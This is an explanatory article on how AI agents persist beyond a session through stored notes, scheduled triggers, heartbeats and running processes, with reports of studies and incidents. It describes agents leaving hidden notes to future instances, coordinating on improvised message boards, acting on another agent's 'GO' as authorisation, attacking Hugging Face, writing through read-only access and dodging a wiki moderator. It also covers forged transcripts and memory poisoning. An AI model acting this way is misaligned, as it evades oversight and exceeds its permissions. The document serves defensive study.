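# Stored Data, Dormant Triggers and Running Processes as Grades of AI Persistence

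## What an AI agent can leave behind when its task ends

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. It may read files, run commands, search the web and change settings, often on its user's own computer and with that user's permissions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as working over many turns, calling tools and modifying state. "State" here means the condition of the files, settings and programs on a machine. Changes to it do not disappear when the agent reports that it has finished.

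An artefact is anything an agent leaves in a computer system, whether a file, a schedule or a program. Some artefacts are stored on a disk and do nothing. Others will start a program at a set time or when somebody uploads code, and a few are programs that are already running. They behave so differently because of how an agent works, and in particular because the language model does little of that work by itself.

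### The model, the harness and the session

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents with operating systems, describes a language model on its own as a mathematical function. The function takes a sequence of tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text) and returns a probability distribution over the next token. It has no side effects, keeps nothing between calls, and runs only when a program sends it text.

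The harness is the software around the model that sends it text, runs its tool calls and keeps its records. People still use the term in different ways, and confusion among practitioners over what "harness" and "scaffold" mean prompted Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can repeat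 hundreds of times. The loop stops when the model returns a message and no tool call, and the user then regains control.

The requests in this loop are stateless, so each one must contain everything the model needs. Codex CLI therefore resends the whole conversation every time, including earlier tool calls and their results. The model's apparent memory of the previous step is text that the harness has kept. When this text grows past a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far.

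A session is one continuous stretch of work by an agent, lasting until it ends or is interrupted. The model then stops computing for that task. The provider's servers still run the same model for other customers, but those requests contain nothing from the finished task. Any later effects of the task on the user's machine have to come from the artefacts the agent left behind.

Agents have acquired the means to leave them quite recently. Li and colleagues count four additions that turned a text predictor into a system that manages a computer's resources:

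- a loop in which the result of one action feeds the choice of the next;
- a fixed interface for calling tools;
- a store of files and notes that later sessions load again;
- a mixed group of features that includes installable extensions, job schedules and background tasks.

A review of documentation and source code found that five widely used agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT) all have persistent memory. All but AutoGPT can start processes through a shell as a standard feature, and AutoGPT can do so in part or outside its default settings. Scheduled starts are standard in Claude Code, OpenHands and AutoGPT, and partial or non-default in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

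### Programs, processes, schedulers and webhooks

Operating-systems textbooks distinguish between a program and a process. A program is a set of instructions, and sometimes fixed data, stored on a disk. *The Abstraction* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), a chapter of a standard textbook, calls it "a lifeless thing". To start a process, which is a running program, the operating system copies the instructions and data from the disk into memory, sets aside memory for the program's working values, connects its input and output, and starts the processor at its first instruction. *The Process Abstraction*, a set of university lecture slides by Casanova, likewise calls a program a "passive entity" and adds that one program can give rise to several processes at once.

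A process can exist without executing instructions. In the textbook's simplified scheme, a process is running when it is executing instructions, ready when it could run but the operating system has given the processor to another process, and blocked when it can do nothing until some event occurs, such as the arrival of data from a disk. A blocked process uses no processor time but keeps its memory and its entry in the operating system's list of processes. A harness that has shown its last message and is waiting for the user to type is blocked, so it is still a live process even though the model is computing nothing.

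"Scheduler" has at least three uses. In textbooks, it is the part of the operating system that chooses which ready process gets the processor next. Li and colleagues apply the term to the model, because its output determines what the agent does next. The scheduler that matters for leftover artefacts is the job scheduler, a program that starts other programs at set times.

Cron is the classic job scheduler on Unix-like systems. According to the manual page for *cron* on Debian, a widely used version of Linux, the operating system starts cron when it boots. Cron loads the stored tables of jobs into memory, then checks every entry once a minute and runs the commands that are due. It also checks each minute for changed tables, so a new entry takes effect without anyone restarting cron.

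An event triggers a webhook, roughly as a set time triggers a cron job. GitHub's *About webhooks* describes how webhooks work on GitHub, a service where developers store and share code. A user creates the webhook once, specifying a kind of event and a web address. From then on, whenever such an event occurs, GitHub sends a request with data about it to that address. A server listening there can respond by, for example, running tests, notifying a colleague or putting the new code into service. The alternative is polling, in which a program repeatedly checks for new events.

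Cron jobs and webhooks each consist of a stored entry, which does nothing by itself, and a listener, an already running program that checks the entry's condition and starts its action. The listener for a cron job is cron. A GitHub webhook needs two running programs, one at GitHub to detect the event and one at the receiving address to act on the request.

### The three grades

What must happen before an artefact has an effect? The answer to that question sorts artefacts into three grades.

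*Stored data*, such as a notes file, a log or an entry in an agent's memory, has no effect until a person or a program reads it. The same is true of a program file that nobody has started.

A *dormant trigger* makes another program act when a condition is met. The condition may be a time, as with a cron job, or an event, as with a webhook.

For a *running process*, nothing further is needed. The program is already in execution, holding memory and receiving processor time.

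An artefact's grade depends on which other programs are running on the machine, as well as on its contents. A cron entry and a note are both text on a disk, but the cron entry is a trigger because cron checks its folder every minute, while no program checks the folder with the notes. On a machine where no program reads cron entries, the same line would be stored data.

A running process can be hard to distinguish from a dormant trigger, because a process can spend nearly all its time waiting. To a user, a program that sleeps until the next minute may look the same as a cron entry due in the next minute. The difference is that the sleeping program is already a process, while the cron entry has no process of its own until cron creates one.

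### The backup example

Suppose a server copies its files to a second disk every night. One morning the copy is missing, and an administrator asks an agent to find out why. The administrator is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. The agent reads the logs, reports that the backup disk is the likely cause, and the session ends. Three artefacts remain on the server: a notes file containing the words "check the disk again", a cron entry that runs a disk check at 02:00 each day, and a program already running in the background that checks the disk every 60 seconds.

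Now suppose the administrator reads the report and moves on to other work, and no one starts another session on that server.

The notes file does nothing. It is worded as an instruction, but no later session begins in this example, so no model reads it or acts on it. After a year the file will be unchanged. If a session did begin and its harness loaded the file, the text would enter the model's input, and the model might well request a disk check.

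At 02:00 on the first night, cron starts the check as a new process, which does its work and exits. This repeats every night until someone deletes the cron entry or turns off cron or the server. A daytime restart makes no difference, because the entry is on the disk and the operating system starts cron again. If the spring clock change skips the hour that begins at 02:00, cron runs the missed job soon afterwards, according to Debian's documentation. Cron also mails any output to the owner of the job table, unless the table names someone else, so nightly warnings from the check may collect in a mailbox that nobody opens.

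The background program was already running when the session ended, and whether it keeps running depends on how the agent started it. If it does, it runs a brief check once a minute. Between checks it waits, using memory but no processor time. It continues until someone kills it, an error ends it or the machine shuts down.

Nothing described so far needs a language model after the session has closed. If the 02:00 check is a short script that compares free disk space with a fixed limit, it is ordinary automation. But the cron entry could instead start the harness with a prompt such as "find out whether the backup disk is healthy and fix what is wrong". A new session would then begin every night, with a model choosing commands, and no person would have asked for that night's work. Both entries are dormant triggers, because the grading records how an artefact comes to act but not how much the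 action can do. This limits its use as a measure of danger.

All three grades occur in existing products. Li and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in isolated containers and inspected what the tools left there. In all three, text that the agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input in the next session. In Claude Code, a scheduled task was still present after the researchers resumed a session, although it did not fire in the non-interactive mode they used. Claude Code also reported that it had stopped a background task whose process was still running.

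### Borrowed concepts and an open question

None of the basic concepts was invented for AI. The concept of a process goes back to the shared computers of the 1960s. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau trace it to papers from 1965 and 1966, one of them on the early operating system Multics. Cron dates from 1975, and the word "webhook" comes from web development in 2007. These concepts apply to agents because a harness is an ordinary program, which starts processes and writes job tables through the same operating system as any other program.

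Operating-system terms do not fit agents perfectly. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks and looked for each one's counterpart in an agent. They judged that only 11 carry over with essentially the same behaviour and that 65 are missing, most of them protections such as resource limits and records that a program cannot alter. Many of these judgements are arguable, since 84 of the 116 rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design, without an experiment or a cited measurement. But one of their examples shows that the word "resume" can mislead when applied to agents. An operating system resumes a suspended process from the instruction where it stopped, whereas a harness resumes a session by reloading text.

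The three grades are an analytical tool drawn from these operating-system concepts and from computer security, where investigators routinely check what on a machine could start again by itself. They are not settled doctrine and do not appear in any law.

These grades are useful for writing rules that forbid AI systems from copying or sustaining themselves without approval, such as the red line on self-copying in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Such rules must specify whether a note, a nightly job or a background program counts. One option is to forbid only artefacts that can start an action without a new human request for it. On a first reading, this would permit the notes file on the backup server and forbid the cron entry and the disk-checking program.

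## Stored data that acts only when it is read

The notes file on the backup server had no effect because no later session started there. But agents often write notes for later sessions to use, and several products now load such notes automatically.

### The life of a note

Suppose the administrator comes back a week later with a different problem, a slow website, and starts a new session on the same server.

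In the earlier session the model returned a tool call containing the words "check the disk again", and the harness saved them to disk.

Whether the model reads the note in the new session depends on where the agent put it. If the file is in an ordinary folder, it enters the model's input only if something opens it. The model might request a command that lists the folder, find a file called "notes" and request a second command that prints it. It might just as well fix the website without looking in the folder, and the note would remain unread.

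By contrast, the harness opens a memory file at the start of every session and copies its contents into the model's input before the model chooses any action. The tools that Li and colleagues examined have memory files for single projects and a user-level file that the harness loads in every project. If a reminder about the backup disk were stored in the user-level file, it would be in the model's input while the model worked on the website or any other task the administrator gave it.

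A harness that loads memory like this is a standing reader, a program or agent that rereads a given store without being asked. The note is still stored data because it cannot start the session in which the harness reads it; the administrator started that session. With a heartbeat, a periodic agent run that a timer starts, the administrator would not have to start the session either, but the timer would then be the trigger.

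Ordinary code loads the note, so that step is predictable. The model's output is much less predictable, because it depends on all of the thousands of tokens in the input, and the note is only a handful of them. The model may request a disk check before it turns to the website, mention the reminder in its report, or produce nothing related to it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A text editor can safely open a file that contains a command to erase the disk, because the editor only displays the characters. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that conventional secure systems keep code and data apart by design. In many applications built on language models, the user's commands and the contents of untrusted documents both reach the model as natural language in the same context window (the text the model receives in one call).

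Ordinary software has had a similar problem. A website that pastes a visitor's text into a database command can end up running part of that text as a command. Programmers dealt with this by sending the command and the text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separate channel, so engineers put markers around documents, label each passage with its source and add warnings in plain language. According to the survey, these practices are useful but "do not create a hard security boundary". The markers are part of the same input, and whether the model follows them depends on its training.

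Security researchers mostly study this weakness as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that an agent will later read. No attacker is necessary, though. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark for harmless text that happens to look like an instruction: to-do items, formatting hints and traces left by other software. "Check the disk again" is this sort of text. The paper reports an inverse scaling law in robustness, meaning that robustness gets worse as models grow. If this also holds for agents' memory files, greater capability alone will not make models ignore stale reminders.

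*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) measures how well Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, separates instructions from other text internally. The model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers took 300 sequences from a collection of instructions and 300 from a collection of user text, averaged the hidden states over each sequence, and compared the two groups at five layers.

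Their yardstick was the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For instruction sequences x and user sequences y,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E is an average over pairs and k is a similarity score, close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two groups have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero. With this kind of similarity score it cannot exceed the square root of 2, about 1.41.

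The MMD was about 0.61 at layer 0, where each token still has its starting values. It rose to about 0.91 at layer 8 and then fell steadily through layers 16, 24 and 31. The researchers conclude that the model partly separates instructions from user text in its early-middle layers but cannot keep them apart up to the layers that determine its output.

That is a reasonable reading, but the numbers are also consistent with others. The two collections presumably differ in vocabulary and style, so some of the distance may reflect wording rather than who is giving orders. The averages are closer together near the output, but the distinction could remain in a few of the many numbers in each hidden state. The experiment also did not count how often the model followed instructions in text that it should have treated as data. The results do suggest that separation inside this model is a matter of degree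 and varies from layer to layer, unlike the firm boundary between code and data in a conventional system.

Researchers are looking for firmer safeguards. The survey lists input regions with fixed types, blocks of data that the model cannot treat as instructions, and policy programs outside the model that decide which content may authorise an action. Memory is difficult for all of these because people want it to direct the agent to some extent, whereas a web page should only inform it. A harness that stripped memory of all influence would be safe from stale reminders, but it would also ignore useful notes, such as one recording the user's preferred date format.

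### How Li and colleagues tested three coding agents

The most direct evidence on what agents' files do in later sessions comes from a comparison of agents with operating systems by Li and colleagues at Nankai University and Tsinghua University. They ran thirteen experiments on 25 of their 116 mechanisms, choosing cases where documentation could not show whether a limit was enforced by the harness's code or was only an instruction in the prompt.

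Every run began in a fresh container, an isolated environment on the researchers' own machines, with no internet access. A run had up to three stages: writing a file, resuming the session and reading the file back. The researchers then inspected the container's processes, files and saved session records, and judged the result from those rather than from the tool's own report. They fixed the product versions (Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0) and connected all three to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. They tested each permission mode separately, from the default to a "bypass" mode.

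In scripted runs, a script took the model's place and issued the tool's own calls, which showed what the harness allows regardless of what a model would choose. In real-model runs, the model made the decisions, and the researchers repeated each combination of tool and setting five times. A scripted run can show that a note's text reaches the model's input, but not that a model would act on it.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. When it occurs in all n runs, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown rate, is n/(n + 3.84). For five out of five this is 0.57, so the true rate could be little more than half. The researchers therefore write that they saw no exception in five runs, and never claim that a result always holds. They chose the 25 mechanisms because they were interesting, not at random. They also tested only one model,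 in non-interactive runs, and report no attack success rates. The experiments can therefore show that a check is missing in a given version of a product, but not how often the missing check causes problems for agents.

### Notes and transcripts in the next session

According to Li and colleagues, the notes that reappeared in the next session loaded "as instructions". The runs were scripted, so they demonstrate only the loading.

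Deleting the memory file did not get rid of the note, because the transcript already contained its text. Each harness saves this record of the conversation so that a user can resume the session later. Material that the agents had fetched was also still in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs. The harness loads the memory file at every start but opens a transcript only when somebody resumes that session. An administrator who deletes "check the disk again" from the memory file therefore keeps it out of new sessions but may bring it back by resuming the old one.

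Transcripts were the more powerful store. The researchers inserted a forged record into a saved transcript, in the tool's own format, and resumed the session. In all eight runs for each tool, the harness loaded the forged record into the model's input as a message from the user. It ignored records in the wrong format in all six runs. The harnesses evidently checked a record's format but not its origin.

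A well-trained model may discount a stray reminder in a memory file because it arrives as part of a document. The forged record arrived under the label used for the user's messages, so the model had no reason to discount it. If somebody forged a record asking for a disk check, the request would look like a human's even though no human had made it.

Li and colleagues do not regard forging a record as an exploit by itself, because it requires permission to change the user's files, and an outsider with that permission could do plenty of damage anyway. But a coding agent normally has this permission as part of its job. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI were able to rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI did not, but only because a filter blocked a particular kind of shell command, and nothing protected the transcript itself. The permission mode did not carry over when a session was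 resumed, so a forged record cannot give a new session the old one's permissions. The researchers wrote the forgeries themselves, with harmless contents, and the result shows that forgery is possible but does not show whether agents tend to do it.

Another of their experiments looked at whether models rely on what they read in notes. The researchers put a false date in a note and gave the agents two tasks in which the date mattered, renewing a certificate and observing a period when nobody may change a system. The false date didn't change the agents' actions in any of 30 runs, because they ran the computer's own date command. When a tool returned a false time instead, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs.

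If the 30 runs without a failure are pooled, the same interval allows a true failure rate of up to about 11%. The contrast between 0 of 30 and 15 of 15 is still large, and it shows that a model can have false text in its input and not act on it. It probably helped that a date is easy to check. "Check the disk again" is an instruction, which can't be true or false, so no command would show that it is out of date.

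The tools had no procedure for reviewing a note before saving it, limiting it to one task or tracking its versions. Li and colleagues recommend adding review, a record of each note's origin, a scope for each task, and deletion that also removes the copies.

### Notes to future instances

For its *System Card* (2025) on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic had an outside firm, Apollo Research, test an early snapshot of Opus 4 for sabotage. Among other things, Apollo found the model "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself" in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Apollo's summary.

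However, the snapshot behaved this way when its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of its input, invited that kind of reasoning. Apollo also thought that the attempts would probably not have worked in practice. An instance of a model is the model at work on one stretch of text, and the next instance receives only what its harness supplies. A hidden note will never reach that instance if no harness loads the file and no later session opens it, so hiding a note from humans may also keep it from the instance meant to read it.

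According to another passage of the card, which the programmer Willison quotes on his weblog, Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an escape from Anthropic's servers if its input implied that it had already started a workable one. Anthropic tentatively attributed this to too much deference to the user, who in these cases was a past instance of the model. If so, a note to a successor is dangerous less because of any loyalty between instances than because the model generally goes along with whatever task its input presents.

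Claude Opus 4 is an old model, and its test results are weak evidence about current ones. A year later, though, agents at OpenAI left text where other agents found it, and this time the text had effects.

### Message boards in a package registry

In spring 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), many of which had no internet access. The agents could install software from the company's own copy of Artifactory, a package registry, which stores software packages for programs to download. Many of the sandboxes shared an Artifactory login.

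According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent on 12 May had a task that depended on a protein database file it could not reach. It saved a message to Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In its reasoning text, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent rated the chance of success as low. The message had no effect for a day. On 13 May, other agents probing Artifactory began to find notes like this and added their own requests and replies. They needed no security flaw to do so, since the shared login already let them write files.

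In training records, OpenAI found cases in which an agent first wrote a note to shared infrastructure as external memory or to test a system, not as a message to other agents. Other agents then found the text, inferred that they were not alone and started using the same place to collaborate. A note can therefore gain readers its writer did not anticipate if other agents can open the store that holds it.

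In early July, OpenAI's security staff rebuilt Artifactory after heavy agent activity had crashed it, which incidentally wiped the messages. By 8 July the board was back, this time with messages written in the names of folders the agents created. Some of these agents had gone through training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI believes that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Deleting the stored text could not undo whatever the agents had learned about leaving and looking for messages, because that was in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

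METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the week that followed. It was written by two members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research. It counts roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the opening message, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. These figures are approximate because the investigators had six days on site, left much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable, and had data that missed a small part of the traffic.

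The agents mostly found the board because they were stuck; no harness loaded it automatically. In their test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Stuck agents searched their surroundings, and Artifactory was one of the few things they could reach. A store can therefore have regular readers even if nobody set it up to be read, provided that many copies of the same model run into the same obstacle within reach of it.

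Some posts on the message board changed what the agents did. According to OpenAI, one agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, noting in its reasoning that the task did not cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents read the same board and declined to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. As with memory files, access to the text did not determine what a model would do with it.

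The board also let work outlast the run that produced it. METR found that about ten hours after one agent set up the main board, a new agent with the same task arrived, received a file of research from its predecessor and was soon assigning work to hundreds of others. On 10 July an agent posted 14 sets of Hugging Face login details, which were available to agents in later evaluations. Stored text and a steady supply of new readers were enough for this, without a program running in the background.

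The agents treated some text as dangerous to read. They had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would search their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had seen its code too early. They called such agents "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the codes.

### A public wiki

The registry was inside OpenAI, but the company's agents also used outside sites. In September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission that its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards. The best documented of these is DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that anybody can edit and that few people still used. Fortune (2026) reports that agents used it for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits. In *Import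 AI 472*, Clark (2026) cites the independent researchers who discovered the posts, who counted 18,000.

Those researchers think the agents were working on a web-lookup task that should have let them read the internet but not write to it. The agents found a way to write through their reading access, then asked one another for answers and pooled the results. The wiki pages would have looked like clutter to a person who came across them, but they offered a possible answer to an agent with the same question. The researchers believe the agents exchanged messages mainly to get help with the task.

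A human moderator eventually started deleting the pages in alphabetical order. According to Willison's timeline, agents noticed the pattern on 19 June and began making backup copies whose names started with "ZZZ", so that the moderator would reach them last. The agents reading the pages made these copies on purpose, whereas the copy of a deleted note in a coding agent's transcript was a by-product of record-keeping. Deleting stored data may therefore not be enough while agents that use it are still active. Agent activity on the wiki fell to zero on 22 June. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down, though a last burst of edits on another topic followed at the start of July.

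OpenAI's statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, classes the episode as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. By 10 September the researchers had added ten more websites to their report. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) notes that most of the newly found sites had not been traced to any company. Volunteers could read everything the agents had posted there, but they could not tell from the posts who had been running the agents.

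## Dormant triggers that wait for a time or an event

The cron entry on the backup server starts the disk check at 02:00 every night whether or not an agent reads it, while a message on a wiki has no effect until an agent opens the page.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has five parts: a condition, a listener, an action, credentials and an end date. In the backup example, the condition is 02:00 every day, and the listener is cron. The action is the command that follows the time in the entry. The credentials are the access rights the action runs with. Cron runs a user's jobs as that user, so a job in the administrator's table can do whatever the administrator's account can do.

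A standard cron entry cannot have an end date. It specifies the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week, but not the year, so even an entry meant for a single date comes due again a year later.

The parts of a webhook can belong to different people. Suppose the agent sets one up so that a server tests the website's code whenever a developer uploads a change to GitHub. The program at the receiving address runs the tests with its own credentials, and whoever controls that program can change the action without touching the webhook. If the receiving address is open to the internet, anyone who learns it can send a request. The usual protection is a signature, which the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver holds the same key and rejects any request whose signature is wrong.

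A start-up entry names a program that the operating system's own start-up software runs when the machine boots or a user logs in. If a server runs for a year without a restart, a boot entry does nothing during that year but still works at the next boot.

All three entries are stored data that depend on a listener, as Claude Code's saved schedules show. In some configurations, Claude Code keeps long-lasting tasks in a file in the project's folder. If a user copies that file to another folder, according to Anthropic, sessions there list the tasks but do not run them, so the copy is only data and not a trigger. A user can also turn off the scheduler with one setting, which stops all scheduled tasks from firing without deleting them.

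Deleting a trigger can leave its prompt behind as ordinary stored data. According to Anthropic, when a user deletes a local task in the Claude desktop app, the folder containing the task's prompt stays on the disk.

ChatGPT users can send one another triggers that are not yet active. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a shared link contains a task's title, instructions and schedule, but none of the creator's connected accounts. Nothing runs for recipients until they schedule a copy, which uses their own accounts.

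MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack methods, lists scheduled jobs, start-up entries and event triggers together under "persistence", its heading for ways to keep access to a machine through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. The category is wider than dormant triggers because it groups methods by what an intruder gains from them. It also includes creating new user accounts, for example, which start nothing by themselves. But a scheduled job counts as persistence even before it first runs.

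Agents can sometimes add triggers to their own harness. Many harnesses support hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points, such as before each tool call. Users usually define hooks in a settings file. When Li and colleagues tested three coding agents in bypass mode, each agent rewrote its own settings file in all five runs. The researchers did not check whether the agents then acted on the changed settings.

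### Fixed scripts and model calls

If the 02:00 entry starts a fixed script, an administrator can read the script in a minute and list everything it might do. The script will do the same a year later unless someone has edited it or changed something it depends on.

If the entry instead starts a harness with a prompt to check the disk and fix what is wrong, the administrator cannot tell from the prompt what will happen. The administrator has approved a goal, and the model chooses commands to pursue it based on each night's logs, tool results and memory files. It may find nothing wrong for a month and then, when the disk fills up, delete old backups to make room.

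The model can change while the entry stays the same. Local tasks in the Claude desktop app can run on the default model set by the user's organisation. If the organisation changes that default, those tasks run on the new model from then on.

A trigger that calls a model also tends to have more access than its task needs. Anthropic's cloud tasks are saved prompts that run on the company's servers at a set time, after an event on GitHub, or when another program calls them. By default, each new task can use every outside service the user has connected, and Anthropic advises users to remove the ones the task doesn't need. Code changes and chat messages from the task appear under the user's name. A second model normally allows or blocks actions that an interactive session might ask the user to approve, although some actions still make the run stop and wait for an answer.

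Anthropic distinguishes the saved prompt from a live request. The model treats the prompt as its assignment, but according to the documentation the prompt "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run". If another program starts the task and includes text, the harness labels that text as untrusted data, and the model is supposed to ignore any instructions in it unless the saved prompt tells it to follow them. This limits what someone with a stolen access token can do, but less firmly than a check in code would, because the label is also text in the model's input.

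Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, found the same division of labour between code and model in AI companions, agents that act as a friend or partner. They read the source code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four ordinary assistants. In both kinds of system, code creates an occasion to act, for instance by using a timer to run the model while the user is away. The model then chooses what to do, such as revising its notes about the user, writing a diary entry about its own day or sending a message.

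Assistants mostly use these wake-ups to continue a task, while companions may justify a message by the relationship alone. If the user has asked not to hear from the agent, some systems block the next message in code, while others only add the refusal to the text the model considers. Feng and colleagues did not run the software, so their study describes what the systems allow but does not measure how often it happens.

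They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. These users understood the timers, and many had set them up themselves, yet they still experienced the agent as making its own choices. They attributed the wake-up to themselves and what followed to the agent, which is a fairly accurate description of the mechanism.

### The OpenClaw heartbeat

OpenClaw is an open-source program for running a personal agent that the user reaches through ordinary messaging apps. It uses cron jobs for tasks at particular times and a heartbeat for everything else. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the heartbeat works. A permanently running program, the gateway, starts an agent turn every 30 minutes by default. The prompt for each turn instructs the model to follow the checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md and to report anything that needs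 attention. The model might answer an email, run a script or write to the user. If it finds nothing to do, it replies with a fixed phrase, which the gateway does not deliver.

OpenClaw supplies the condition and the listener here, but the checklist is a text file that the agent can edit, so the agent can give itself recurring work without creating a schedule. If it adds "check the disk again" to the checklist, the model receives that instruction 48 times a day.

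*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that by default the chat window shows only the agent's alerts, not the heartbeat's prompt or the tool calls and results that follow. Yet the heartbeat runs in the same session as the user's conversation, and the model processes the heartbeat's prompt much like another message from the user. Whatever the agent read in the background can then influence its answer to the user's next question.

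To measure this influence, Zhang and colleagues built a replica of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They planted false claims about software security, financial decisions and academic references, with no hidden commands, where OpenClaw agents would come across them during heartbeats. The claims misled the agents within the same session in up to 61% of cases, and the strongest factor was apparent agreement among many other accounts. When the agents saved their memories in the normal way, the false claims went into long-term memory in up to 91% of cases. The influence on behaviour in a later session reached 76%.

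These are the highest rates across the conditions tested, not estimates of how often an ordinary user would encounter the problem. False claims still carried over into later sessions when the researchers mixed them with harmless posts. The experiments used the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw. In February, a developer proposed deleting from the saved conversation any heartbeat turns in which the agent found nothing. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the heartbeat would still share a session with the user.

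Early heartbeats were unreliable. Shapira and colleagues gave a group of OpenClaw agents email accounts, chat access and their own virtual machines, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Scheduled tasks frequently failed to fire, and a person often had to notice the failure and restart the job or tell the agent to check its email. An upgrade on 10 February, midway through the study, fixed some faults.

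An agent with a long task could have written the remaining steps into its checklist and worked through them over many heartbeats. The agents rarely or never did this, even after instructions to act autonomously, and instead asked their owners what to do. The faulty scheduler may explain part of this, but even after the repair, the researchers did not see the behaviour unless a person had explicitly told an agent to work that way. The models of early 2026 therefore took little unprompted action even when they were able to, though this is weak evidence about later and more capable models.

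### How products limit their triggers

The main commercial products now let users create schedules by asking for them in conversation, but they differ in what keeps a schedule active and what ends it.

| Kind of task | What can start a run | Does it outlive the session? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled task | A time, or on some paid plans an event in Gmail, Slack or GitHub | Yes, but deleting the associated chat pauses it | An end condition or the user; a recurring task can be set never to end, though inactive tasks may pause |
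| Claude Code session task | A time | It stops when the session closes and returns if the user resumes the session | Seven days for recurring tasks; one-time tasks delete themselves after running |
| Claude desktop local task | A time | Yes, but it runs only while the app is open and the computer awake | The user pauses or deletes it; one-time tasks switch themselves off |
| Claude cloud task | A time, a call from another program or an event on GitHub | Yes, even when the user's computer is off | The user pauses or deletes it; it also turns off after 72 hours without a needed GitHub connection |

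OpenAI mainly limits how many tasks a user can have and how often they run. A user can have 3 active tasks on the free plan, 5 on Plus and 15 on Pro. Free users can run a recurring task at most once a day, and paying users at most once an hour. Event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day across all of a user's tasks, though the daily limit adds no restriction because it is 24 times the hourly one. These limits control costs but do little about a task that has lost its purpose. A Pro user with 15 hourly tasks can make 360 runs a day within the limits, and a run can use up part of the user's allowance even if it produces no message.

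In Claude Code, a recurring task fires one last time after seven days and then deletes itself. Anthropic says this limit "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". Anyone who needs the task for longer has to create it again or use a desktop or cloud task.

Claude Code also has a mode in which the model schedules its own next wake-up. After each run, the model picks a delay between one minute and one hour, and the program displays the delay and the reason for it. If the model neither sets a wake-up nor ends the loop, the program schedules a wake-up about 20 minutes later. If the model doesn't set one after that run either, the loop ends. The seven-day limit applies here too. It works well for loops that people forget about, but it would be weaker against an agent trying to keep running, because the model has the tools to create tasks and could presumably start a new loop when the old one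 expires.

A limit on how often a task runs can also apply to users but not to the agent. In the Claude desktop app, the custom schedule form rejects intervals shorter than an hour. According to Anthropic, Claude "isn't held to the once-per-hour limit", and a user can ask it to schedule a run every 30 minutes. For cloud tasks, Anthropic rejects schedules more frequent than hourly.

Some schedules are created without a user asking for them. When a user connects a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature, ChatGPT may add a task called "Weekly finances update". OpenAI's help page explains why users might receive an update they did not create. Once the task is added, a model reviews the user's finances every week until the user pauses or deletes it.

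A different approach is to check unprompted runs more closely. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for long-lived agents that runs all its tests for malicious instructions on input from the scheduler or the email inbox. It skips some of these tests when the operator types a message, because an operator may have good reasons to discuss the system's own safeguards.

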